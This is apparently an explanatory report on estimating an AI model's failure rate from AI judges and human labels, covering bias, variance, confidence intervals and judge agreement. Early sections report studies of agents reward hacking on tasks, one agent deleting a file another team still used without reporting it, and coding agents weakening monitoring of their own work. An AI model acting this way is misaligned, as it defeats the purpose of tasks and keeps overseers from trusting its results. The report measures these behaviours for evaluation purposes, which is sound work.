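# Estimating a Model's Failure Rate from AI Judges, Human Labels, or Both

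## What a failure rate is and how an estimate of it can be wrong

The failure rate of an AI model is the probability that one of its outputs, drawn from a stated population of prompts and responses, falls short of a stated standard. The standard may concern safety (the model should not help anyone build a weapon) or competence (the code should run). Evaluators can't observe the rate directly, so they take a sample of outputs, decide which are failures, and report the share. That share will differ from the failure rate by an amount that depends on the sample size and on who decides which outputs are failures. People can do this, but it takes time and money. A second AI model, called a judge, can do it much more cheaply but makes its own mistakes.

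Developers want failure rates to help them decide whether a model is fit to release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a laboratory needs to know before a release how a model is likely to behave in real use and where it might bring new risks. Companies that buy or host models make a similar decision with less information, since most public safety data come from the developers' own tests, as a Ukrainian news report points out (InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)).

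That report covered the December 2026 launch of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security company Gray Swan. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps) satisfies the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, and that the uncertainty is large. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer cannot tell whether the agent cheats in about one run in 80 or one in 13.

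Each of these percentages is calculated from many judgments about individual runs. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Someone or something has to decide whether this was cheating. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that detection usually relies on human inspection or AI judges, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants detectable hacks in the tasks, so that a program can recognise them. Only evaluators who build the tasks themselves can do this, and much of what developers want to know concerns ordinary use, where nobody has planted hacks.

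### A rate belongs to a model and a population

A model has no single failure rate, because it fails more or less often depending on what people ask of it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 offensive-security tasks under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 runs separately. The propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions against cheating grew stricter. The models and tasks stayed the same, so the wording of the prompt accounts for the drop. Both figures can be correct because they describe different populations.

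A failure rate also depends on its denominator. Without any instruction against cheating, the models in that study passed 41.5% of their attempts and honestly solved 26.1%. Passes that involved cheating therefore made up 37.1% of successful runs and about 15% of all attempts, and either number could be reported as the cheating rate.

Failure rates vary similarly in records of real use, but the causes are harder to isolate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, used AI judges to score 8,600 sessions with coding agents. The judges found severe cases of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own traffic. The users, the tasks or the mix of models could each explain the gap. The rates also depend on the standard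 for failure. A case counted as severe only if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences, and a looser rubric would have produced a higher rate in at least the public dataset.

A laboratory that wants to know how a model will behave after release therefore has to sample from something close to its future use. For one such study, OpenAI took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges, and had five of its models write a new final response to each. This produced about half a million responses, far more than people could reasonably read. A judge graded them in 19 categories of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with production rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this general kind of simulation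 predicted production rates substantially better than the baselines. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation predicted the trend correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Predicting a trend is easier than predicting a rate, and choosing the population well does not correct a judge's grading errors.

### Two labels and four outcomes

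To study the judge's mistakes one needs a notation for them. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, attach two labels to every output. One comes from an expensive and reliable source, such as a human expert, and the other from the judge. Write H for the human label and A for the AI judge's label. Each equals 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not, so a "positive" here is always bad news about the model. Three probabilities then describe the whole situation:

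θ = Pr(H = 1), the failure rate;

TPR = Pr(A = 1 | H = 1), the true positive rate, or the share of real failures that the judge flags;

The false positive rate, FPR = Pr(A = 1 | H = 0), is the share of acceptable outputs that the judge flags as failures.

The difference J = TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index, is a rough measure of the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags failures and acceptable outputs at the same rate, because such a judge's verdicts give no information about which outputs are failures.

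These definitions assume that the human label is correct. Efroni's remark about human inspection is a reason to keep that assumption in mind. Strictly speaking, TPR and FPR measure how far the judge agrees with people.

Suppose a model has a true failure rate of θ = 0.10 and its judge has TPR = 0.85 and FPR = 0.08, so J = 0.77. Of all outputs, 0.10 × 0.85 = 8.5% are failures that the judge catches, and 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2% are acceptable outputs that it flags. Subtraction gives the other two cells of the table.

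| | Judge flags the output (A = 1) | Judge passes the output (A = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (H = 1) | 8.5% caught failures | 1.5% missed failures | 10.0% |
| Not a failure (H = 0) | 7.2% false alarms | 82.8% correctly passed | 90.0% |
| Total | 15.7% | 84.3% | 100% |

Nearly half of this judge's flags are false alarms, even though it agrees with people on 91.3% of outputs. Acceptable outputs outnumber failures nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

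An evaluator does not see this table. In the example, the evaluator has n = 200 outputs graded by both people and the judge, and N = 10,000 more graded by the judge alone. On average, the 200 outputs with paired labels include 20 failures. The judge flags 17 of these, along with about 14 acceptable outputs. There are two obvious estimates of θ. The human-only estimate is the share of failures among the 200 human labels. The judge-only estimate is the share of the 10,000 outputs that the judge flags, with no correction for its errors.

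### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Any single estimate may be close to the truth by luck, so statisticians assess the method that produced it. They imagine repeating the whole process many times with new outputs from the same population, and ask how the resulting estimates would compare with the true failure rate.

The bias of an estimate is the difference between its average over those repetitions and the true failure rate. The human-only estimate would average 10%, so its bias is zero. The judge-only estimate would average 15.7%, a bias of 5.7 percentage points. Bias here means net error, not prejudice, so a judge with equal numbers of false alarms and missed failures would produce an unbiased estimate, however many outputs it got wrong.

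Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average, whether or not that average is close to the true failure rate. It is the mean squared distance from that average, and its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to picture. The standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points for the human-only estimate and 0.36 for the judge-only estimate, which uses fifty times as many outputs.

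An evaluator who has to choose between the two needs a single measure that takes in both kinds of error. The usual one is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Write θ̂ for the estimate, m for its average over repetitions and E for "the average of". Then:

θ̂ − θ = (θ̂ − m) + (m − θ)

(θ̂ − θ)² = (θ̂ − m)² + 2(m − θ)(θ̂ − m) + (m − θ)²

MSE = E[(θ̂ − θ)²] = variance + 0 + bias²

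The middle term vanishes because m − θ is a fixed number and θ̂ − m averages to zero by the definition of m. For the judge-only estimate, the sum is 0.36² + 5.7², or about 32.6 squared percentage points, almost all of it from bias. For the human-only estimate, the sum is 4.5 squared percentage points, all of it from variance. The square root of each sum is the root mean squared error (RMSE), a typical size of error in percentage points. It is 5.7 for the judge-only estimate and 2.1 for the human-only estimate.

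MSE penalises an estimate that is two points too low as much as one that is two points too high. This is a limitation in safety work, where a team deciding whether to release a model may have good reason to worry more about underestimating its failure rate than overestimating it.

In this report, the "bias–variance trade-off" concerns the choice between ways of estimating one number, θ. Shen and colleagues use the phrase in this sense when they describe an estimator that allows a little bias to reduce variance. The phrase can mislead readers who know it from machine learning, where the algebra is the same but the choice is usually about how complex a model to fit. A very simple model misses real patterns in the data, which is bias, while a very flexible one also fits the noise and changes with every new training set, which is variance and leads to overfitting. The two senses are related,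 since Shen and colleagues also call the limits they place on the judge's error rates a form of "regularization", a machine-learning term for restraining a fit.

### Intervals and coverage

Published rates often come with a confidence interval, a range computed from the sample by a rule meant to capture the true rate in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true rate is its coverage. If a thousand teams each graded their own 200 outputs from the example and computed sound 95% intervals, about 950 of those intervals would contain the true rate of 10%, and each would extend roughly four points either side of its estimate. The 95% describes how often the rule works over many repetitions, so a team cannot tell whether its own interval contains the true rate.

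An interval's coverage can fall far below its stated level when the interval allows for the wrong kind of error. The standard formula for a percentage allows only for chance in which outputs were sampled, not for mistakes in grading them. If an evaluator applies it to the judge's 10,000 verdicts, the interval is less than a point and a half wide and its centre is nearly six points too high, so its coverage of the true failure rate is practically zero. A narrow interval around a published failure rate is therefore good evidence that many outputs were graded, but not that they were graded correctly.

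### How much the judge's labels reveal about the human ones

We can use the paired labels to measure how closely the judge follows people. The most important measure for combining the two sources is ρ², the squared correlation between H and A. It is the share of the variance in the human labels that a linear prediction from the judge's labels accounts for. It is 0 when the judge's labels don't help to linearly predict the human ones, and 1 when the two always agree.

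For two yes-or-no labels ρ² has a simple form. Write q for the judge's flag rate, θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR, which is 0.157 in the example. The formula that Shen and colleagues give is then

ρ² = J² θ(1 − θ) / [q(1 − q)]

With the example's numbers, the numerator is 0.77² × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0534 and the denominator is 0.157 × 0.843 = 0.1324, so ρ² = 0.40.

That is much lower than the 91.3% of outputs the judge gets right, but raw agreement is a poor guide when failures are uncommon. A judge that never flagged anything would get 90% of outputs right and be useless to an evaluator. Like the failure rate, ρ² depends on the population. If half of the outputs were failures and the judge kept the same TPR and FPR, ρ² would rise to about 0.60.

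## The judge-only estimate: precise but biased

On average, the judge-only estimate equals the judge's flag rate, q = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR. Subtracting the true failure rate gives its bias:

q − θ = FPR(1 − θ) − (1 − TPR)θ

The first term is the share of all outputs that are false alarms, which raise the estimate, and the second is the share that are missed failures, which lower it. In the running example the bias is 0.08 × 0.90 − 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.072 − 0.015 = 0.057, so a model that fails 10% of the time appears to fail 15.7% of the time. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) derive the same formula for a model's benchmark score in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* and call it the judge bias.

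The standard 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.157 × 0.843 / 10,000), or about 0.7 points, on either side of the estimate. It runs from about 15.0% to 16.4% and does not contain the true rate.

### More labels, lower coverage

Having the judge grade more outputs reduces the variance but not the bias, so the interval narrows around 15.7% rather than the true rate of 10%. The table gives the interval's typical half-width in the running example and how often it would contain the true rate.

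| Outputs graded by the judge | Half-width of the 95% interval | Coverage of the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | about 70% |
| 200 | 5.0 points | about 36% |
| 500 | 3.2 points | about 4% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | practically 0 |

With 100 verdicts, the interval is wide enough that it usually contains the true failure rate, but with 1,000 it is so narrow that it almost always misses. The RMSE cannot fall below 5.7 points however many outputs the judge grades, because grading more outputs does not reduce the judge's bias.

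Survey researchers call a similar effect the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. Compared with figures from India's vaccination portal, the larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, had an average error of 37%, while the smaller one, with a median sample of 2,700, had an average error of 14%. A large sample doesn't protect against bias, whether the bias comes from who answers a survey or from how a judge grades.

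### The one failure rate at which the errors cancel

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes that the uncorrected share is unbiased only when the judge is perfect. Strictly, there is one exception, since equal numbers of false alarms and missed failures cancel. Setting the bias to zero and solving for θ gives

θ* = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

For the judge in the example, this rate is 0.08 / 0.23, or about 35%. The judge-only estimate is too high when the true failure rate is below that and too low when it is above. A model that fails 20% of the time would appear to fail 23.4%, and one that fails 60% of the time would appear to fail 54.2%.

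This makes it risky to validate a judge on one model and then trust it on the next. Suppose a team tests the judge on an early version of its model, which fails 35% of the time. The judge's estimate is 35%, human graders find about the same rate, and the team concludes that the judge is accurate. Further training then lowers the true failure rate to 10%, but the same judge's estimate is now 15.7%. The team also underestimates its progress, because a 25-point improvement appears as about 19 points. When the judge's error rates are fixed, the measured difference between any two models is the true difference multiplied by J, which is 0.77 here.

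*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the same pattern for accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. In its example, the judge's errors cancel when accuracy is 75%. The judge overestimates accuracy for models below that level and underestimates it for models above it. So as models improve, a judge with fixed error rates tends to overestimate their failure rate, which matters most when failures are very rare.

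Real judges can also err in the other direction. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece was valid. Human experts graded the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback counts as a failure, these judges had an FPR below 4% and a TPR below 25%.

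The errors of a judge exactly at those two limits cancel at a failure rate of 5%, so at a true rate of 7.5% it gives an estimate of 5.6%, which is too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught far more of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Those error rates would turn a true failure rate of 7.5% into an estimate of 19%. Gemini has the higher J of the two and is better at telling valid from invalid feedback, but its uncorrected estimate is further from the true rate.

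The choice of judge can therefore matter more than anything the evaluator does afterwards. Human experts put Qwen Coder Plus's failure rate at 7.2%, while the 14 judges' estimates ranged from 2.4% to 24.8%. Some of that spread may come from formatting problems, since about 9.7% of the judges' outputs lacked a usable label. The judges were also models from 2025 and earlier, tested on a single task, so the numbers may not carry over to current judges, although the arithmetic that links error rates to bias still applies.

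### What agreement with people guarantees

Evaluators often defend an uncorrected judge by saying that it agrees with people, and there is substantial evidence that judges do. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as human annotators agree with one another. In one study it cites, GPT-4 matched the human consensus more often than individual human raters did.

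Agreement, however, counts all the judge's mistakes, while bias depends on how far they cancel. Write r for the share of outputs on which the judge and the human label agree. Then

1 − r = FPR(1 − θ) + (1 − TPR)θ

This is the bias formula with a plus sign in place of the minus. The bias therefore cannot exceed 1 − r in either direction, and it reaches that limit when all the judge's mistakes are of one kind. Dorner and colleagues prove that such judges can exist for any level of agreement, provided the true rate leaves enough cases for the judge to get wrong in that way.

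In the running example r is 91.3%, so the bias could be as large as 8.7 points in either direction. For a model that fails 10% of the time, judges with that agreement could report any failure rate from 1.3% to 18.7%. The example's judge makes mistakes of both kinds, which partly cancel, so its bias is 5.7 points, 3 points below the limit.

Researchers often instead report Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. In the example, chance agreement is 77.4%, so κ = (0.913 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.61. By a common convention, this just qualifies as "substantial agreement", even though the judge overstates the failure rate by more than half.

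Comparing two models is harder still, because the judge may be too harsh on one and too lenient on the other. Agreement alone guarantees the right order only if the true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 17.4 points here. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and Dorner and colleagues calculate that evaluators would then need agreement above 99% on every model to be sure of ranking them correctly. Many judges will do better than this worst-case bound, but an evaluator who knows only r can't tell whether a particular judge does.

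A judge also doesn't need high agreement to rank models well. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct answer to a multiple-choice question only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It ranked models almost perfectly because its errors didn't depend on which model it was grading. Its estimate of each model's score would still be wrong.

Studies often combine several human ratings into one label and measure the judge's agreement with it. When the raters disagree among themselves, the score is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would agree with the rest of the panel, as He, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They propose grouping outputs by how much the human raters agreed, and comparing the judge with a held-out person within each group. This gives a fairer picture of the judge's skill,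 but it still measures agreement, so the same bound on bias still applies.

### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues, whose main result is a limit on how many human labels a judge can save, also describe a case in which the judge ranks a whole set of models in the wrong order. The judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions and marks a model wrong whenever their answers differ. Every model being evaluated correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong.

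Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 and five more correctly, so its true failure rate is 15%. Model B answers those 80 and 15 more correctly, so its true failure rate is 5%. Each model repeats the judge's wrong answers on the questions it gets wrong. The judge marks any answer that differs from its own as a failure, so it reports a failure rate of 5% for A and 15% for B. The better model gets the worse score because each of the judge's mistakes that a model avoids is counted as a failure.

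The researchers illustrated this in 2024 with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. They had GPT-4, which got 84% of the questions right, evaluate Claude Sonnet and a series of fictitious models, which they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. The corrections lowered the models' standing. In a more realistic test, Llama-3 70B, which got 79% of the questions right, judged the ten leading models of July 2024. Its ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed. Much stronger judges now exist, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but the same problem could recur with any judge when a new model surpasses it and the two share most of their remaining mistakes.

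A reversal does not require such a neat arrangement. Fiedler recently compared two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it appeared 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large was the judge (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3) and 11.5 points less accurate when Gemma 4 31B was. Both judges' intervals exclude zero, so an evaluator using either one would have confidently chosen the wrong model.

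The judges' error rates differed sharply between the two models. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which of Gemma 3's answers were correct. On mathematics questions, J was higher for both models and the true difference between them was only 0.3 points. Both judges still produced estimated gaps of about four points in the wrong direction, again with intervals that exclude zero.

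### Significance tests on judge scores

Many researchers use judges to test whether two or more groups differ, for instance whether a new prompt improves a model's answers. They check the judge against a small set of human labels, report high agreement, and then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, September 2026) examines how often this leads to false positives. A false positive here is a test that reports a difference between groups when none exists, which is separate from the judge's FPR.

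Arawjo ran simulations in which the groups had the same true quality, so any reported difference was spurious. The simulated judges had faults documented in earlier research. Some gave one group slightly higher scores than another, some rewarded a feature such as length, some avoided the ends of the scale, and some were usually accurate but occasionally far off. Arawjo varied these faults one at a time and in combination, along with the number of items and the amount of random noise, and repeated each scenario 200 times. A sound test at the usual 5% level should report a difference in 5% of these trials. Across the main set of combined faults, tests on uncorrected scores reported a difference in about 15% to 17%.

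Surprisingly, better agreement between judge and human scores often came with more false positives. On five-point ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when standard agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the risk rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human scores.

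A likely explanation is that random noise lowers agreement and also scatters the scores so widely that the test misses a small bias in favour of one group. Removing the noise improves agreement, but the bias remains and the test can now detect it. This is the same problem as the narrowing interval around 15.7%. Correlation is especially uninformative here because it does not change if the judge adds a constant to every score.

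With yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduces the risk, as expected from the bound on bias, but not enough to make the tests safe. In a larger set of simulations, a judge with κ = 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time. The rate depends on how strongly the judge favours one group, since a bias that is equal across groups cancels when one group's average is subtracted from another's. When an evaluator estimates a single model's failure rate, there is no subtraction to cancel the bias.

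Arawjo also gives a demonstration with real data, in which a fictional researcher wants to know whether the quality of students' writing differs by topic. The data are 860 essays on four topics by students in the United States who were learning English. Trained human raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47).

The researcher in the story follows what many would consider good practice, averaging the scores of six judges from six providers and using calibration examples from essays on other topics. Two people then grade 30 random essays per topic without knowing which topic each came from, and the judges' agreement with them is "substantial" (weighted κ = 0.66). In a test on the judges' scores, the difference between topics is highly significant (p = 0.00019), as are three of the six pairwise comparisons at the usual threshold.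 These differences do not reflect the human scores. They arose because the judges rated essays on "Being busy" about 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and essays on "Distance learning" about 0.06 points too low.

When Arawjo redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times, the median κ was 0.63, so the researcher would usually have felt reassured. The false finding would still have appeared every time, because the test used only the judges' scores, which never changed. After Arawjo corrected the test with the human grades, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

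Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, and several of the judges were small or old models, so we can't infer from this example how often published findings are wrong. The example does show that a judge can pass a careful check of agreement with human labels and still produce a wrong conclusion. The human labels were used to validate the judge but not to adjust the result.

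### Why the errors do not average out

A judge's mistakes tend not to cancel out over thousands of outputs, because judges respond to features that many outputs share. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that models used as judges favour longer answers and answers with lists, regardless of quality. A judge with this bias will pass some long answers that fail and flag some short answers that are fine.

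Arawjo constructed a case in which a judge's bias hid a real improvement. A new prompt made a model's feedback both better and shorter, with a true gain of 1.5 points out of 25. Scores from a judge that rewarded length showed a drop of 0.08 points, with zero well inside the interval, even though the judge's agreement with human grades was 0.83.

Judges may also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that this matters most when a judge compares two answers side by side. It should matter less for a failure rate, where the judge usually grades one output at a time. The survey also describes models' tendency to prefer their own responses. This is a particular concern when a developer uses one of its models to grade another, since the judge could miss more failures in its own family's outputs. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior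 – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) still lists this preference among known biases, but other factors also influence verdicts. In Fiedler's biology comparison, Gemma 4 wrongly ranked Gemma 3, a model from its own family, below Qwen.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, because judges that share a bias will confirm one another's errors. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models score the answers of 32 models to 100 tasks, at 11 settings of randomness. The judges' overall rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. The researchers argue that much of the consensus comes from shared reliance on surface features, and find that just giving judges the same rubric structure restores 62% of their total agreement.

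Jain and colleagues found a similar limit: a majority vote of their 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Treating feedback as invalid whenever at least four judges rejected it raised this to 30.9%. Once the researchers had repaired the missing labels, the four-judge rule also cut the largest error in any model's rate to 2.8 points. But they needed human labels to find that four was the right threshold.

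An evaluator can correct for answer length or shuffle the order of answers, and both are worth doing. Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and remove every bias this way. An evaluator can instead use human labels to measure the judge's net error on the model in question, without identifying the causes.

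## The human-only estimate: unbiased but wide

Leaving the judge out removes its bias, but the human-only estimate varies much more from sample to sample. In the running example, a sample of 200 outputs can easily give 7% or 13% instead of 10%.

The size of this scatter follows from the fact that each label H is either 0 or 1. Squaring such a number changes nothing, so H² has the same average as H, which is θ. The variance of one label is therefore

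Var(H) = E[H²] − (E[H])² = θ − θ² = θ(1 − θ)

When the outputs are independent draws, their variances add, and the sum of n labels has variance nθ(1 − θ). The estimate is that sum divided by n, which divides the variance by n²:

Var(θ̂) = θ(1 − θ) / n

With θ = 0.10 and n = 200, the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points, the figure used earlier, and the 95% interval is about ±4.2 points. The table gives the interval's half-width (1.96 standard deviations) for other sample sizes and for a rarer failure.

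| Human labels | Half-width if θ = 10% | Half-width if θ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Going from ±4.2 points to ±2.1 takes 800 labels instead of 200. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, rearrange the formula to give the number of labels needed for a chosen standard deviation τ, which is θ(1 − θ)/τ². For an interval of about ±1 point, τ is half a point, which requires 3,600 labels, or 300 hours of grading at five minutes per output. Matching the ±0.7 points from the judge's 10,000 verdicts would take about 6,800 human labels.

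Rarer failures have narrower intervals in absolute terms but wider ones relative to the rate. With 200 labels, the margin of error is about two-fifths of the rate when the rate is 10%, and almost as large as the rate itself when it is 2%.

The formula also assumes that the outputs fail independently, which is often false when an evaluation runs each prompt several times. Suppose the 200 outputs are five responses to each of 40 prompts, and the labels of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the estimate is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the 200 labels give about as much precision as 67 independent ones. The estimate is still unbiased, but an interval calculated as if the labels were independent is too narrow.

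### Why the textbook interval fails

An evaluator does not know θ and so cannot calculate the variance exactly. The textbook solution, called the Wald interval, puts the estimate in its place:

θ̂ ± 1.96 × √(θ̂(1 − θ̂) / n)

This substitution works well only when the sample contains plenty of failures. A sample with unusually few failures gives an estimate that is too low and an interval too short to reach the true rate. If a model fails 2% of the time, about 9% of samples of 200 produce a Wald interval that misses the true rate. Nearly all of those intervals lie entirely below it, making the model look safer than it is.

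Two other intervals avoid the substitution. The Wilson interval keeps every value of θ that is compatible with the data when the standard deviation is calculated from that value of θ and not from the estimate:

|θ̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ) / n)

Solving this for θ gives a quadratic equation whose two roots are the ends of the interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval also drops the normal approximation and uses exact binomial probabilities. If people find 20 failures in 200 outputs, its lower end is the failure rate at which 20 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 20 or fewer would. For that sample, the Wald interval runs from 5.8% to 14.2%, the Wilson interval from 6.6% to 14.9%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 6.2% to 15.0%.

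Here the three hardly differ, but their coverage diverges as failures become scarcer. The figures below come directly from the binomial distribution.

| Human labels | True failure rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| 50 | 10% | 88% | 97% | 97% |
| 200 | 2% | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

Clopper–Pearson intervals always have at least 95% coverage, but they are usually a little wider than necessary. Wilson intervals have close to 95% coverage on average, but it can dip below that, as it does here for the rarer failure. Wilson is a sensible default for routine estimates. A team that has to guarantee that a failure rate is below some limit has more reason to use Clopper–Pearson.

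### No failures in 200 outputs

The Wald interval's coverage is 64% because, when a model fails 2% of the time, 36% of samples of 50 contain no failures. In those samples the estimate is zero, the formula gives a standard deviation of zero, and the interval is the single point 0%, which excludes the true rate of 2%.

Suppose people grade 200 outputs and find no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the binomial distribution gives a limit on how far above. A model with failure rate θ passes all 200 checks with probability (1 − θ)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the result does not rule out at the 95% level:

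(1 − θ)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

The upper bound is therefore about 1.5%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of outputs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk of underestimating the failure rate. The upper end of a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is slightly higher, at 1.8%.

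Finding no failures in 200 graded outputs is thus weak evidence about rare failures. A model that fails 1% of the time would show no failures in 13% of such evaluations, and a model that fails 1.5% of the time, the upper bound, would fail about 15,000 times in a million conversations. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, people would have to grade about 3,000 outputs without finding a failure. One failure among the 200 raises the bound from 1.5% to 2.35%.

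### Evaluations with fewer than 100 outputs

Many evaluations are much smaller than this. Arawjo also ran simulations to find which intervals remain reliable with 15 to 100 items. Some used synthetic data, and others used small random samples from large benchmarks, with the score on the full benchmark treated as the true score. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single failure rate.

The firmest advice is against bootstrap intervals, which many researchers consider safe because they assume so little. A bootstrap draws new samples from the evaluator's own data, with replacement, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. In Arawjo's simulations, these intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting. For differences between two systems tested on the same pass-or-fail items, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. If an evaluator observes 200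 passes and no failures, every resample also contains 200 passes, so the interval is the single point 0%.

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. This cutoff is a practical choice, since a Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for any n but would be too wide to be of much use with so few items.

Even 20 items give a very imprecise estimate. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a fictional student tests eight prompts on the same 20 customer-support tickets. The two best prompts fail on 35% of them and the worst on 65%, but the Wilson intervals overlap, running from 18% to 57% and from 43% to 82%. Arawjo had results for 120 tickets and could draw thousands of 20-ticket samples from them. Picking the prompt with the best score in a sample led to a sub-optimal choice 43% of the time. A properly corrected comparison ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of 20-ticket samples,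 but in 97% of 80-ticket samples.

### Whether the outputs are a random draw

All these intervals measure only chance error. The claim that the human-only estimate is unbiased depends on two assumptions. The first is that the graded outputs are a random sample of the population of interest.

Choi and colleagues show how much the estimate depends on random selection by asking what we can learn from the labels without it. In the running example, people find about 20 failures among 200 outputs, and another 10,000 outputs have no human label. If nothing connects the graded outputs to the rest, the ungraded ones could all be fine or all be failures, so the failure rate of the whole batch could be anything from 0.2% to 98.2%. Random selection narrows this range to an interval about eight percentage points wide.

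In simulations, random selection gave nearly unbiased estimates, as theory predicts. Choi and colleagues simulated partial audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 benchmark questions. About 19.5% of the answers were wrong. They repeated each audit 5,000 times, sampling answers at random within groups defined by the model's stated confidence. The average estimate stayed close to the true rate at every audit budget, even though the confidence scores were unreliable.

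People often grade the outputs that are easiest to get, such as those users complained about. Grading only the outputs that the example's judge had flagged would give a failure rate of 54%. Evaluators can select some outputs with higher probability than others if they know each one's chance of selection and weight it accordingly, but they don't know those chances for outputs that users complained about. Labels left over from an earlier version of the model also come from the wrong population.

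A random sample can also become biased after it is drawn. Suppose graders skip 20 of the 200 outputs because the transcripts are too long to follow, and six of those 20 are failures. The remaining 180 contain 14 failures, so the estimated rate is 7.8%, while the rate in the full sample is 10%. The evaluator can show how much the skipped outputs might matter by reporting how many there were and calculating the rate under both extremes, which is 7% if all 20 are acceptable and 17% if all are failures.

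### When people mislabel outputs

The second premise is that the human label is the truth. If it is not, people have a true positive rate and a false positive rate of their own, here TPR_H and FPR_H, and the share of outputs they flag is, on average,

h = θ × TPR_H + (1 − θ) × FPR_H

This is the formula for the judge's flag rate, with people in place of the judge. Choi and colleagues point out in an appendix on imperfect human labels that the bias also has the same form.

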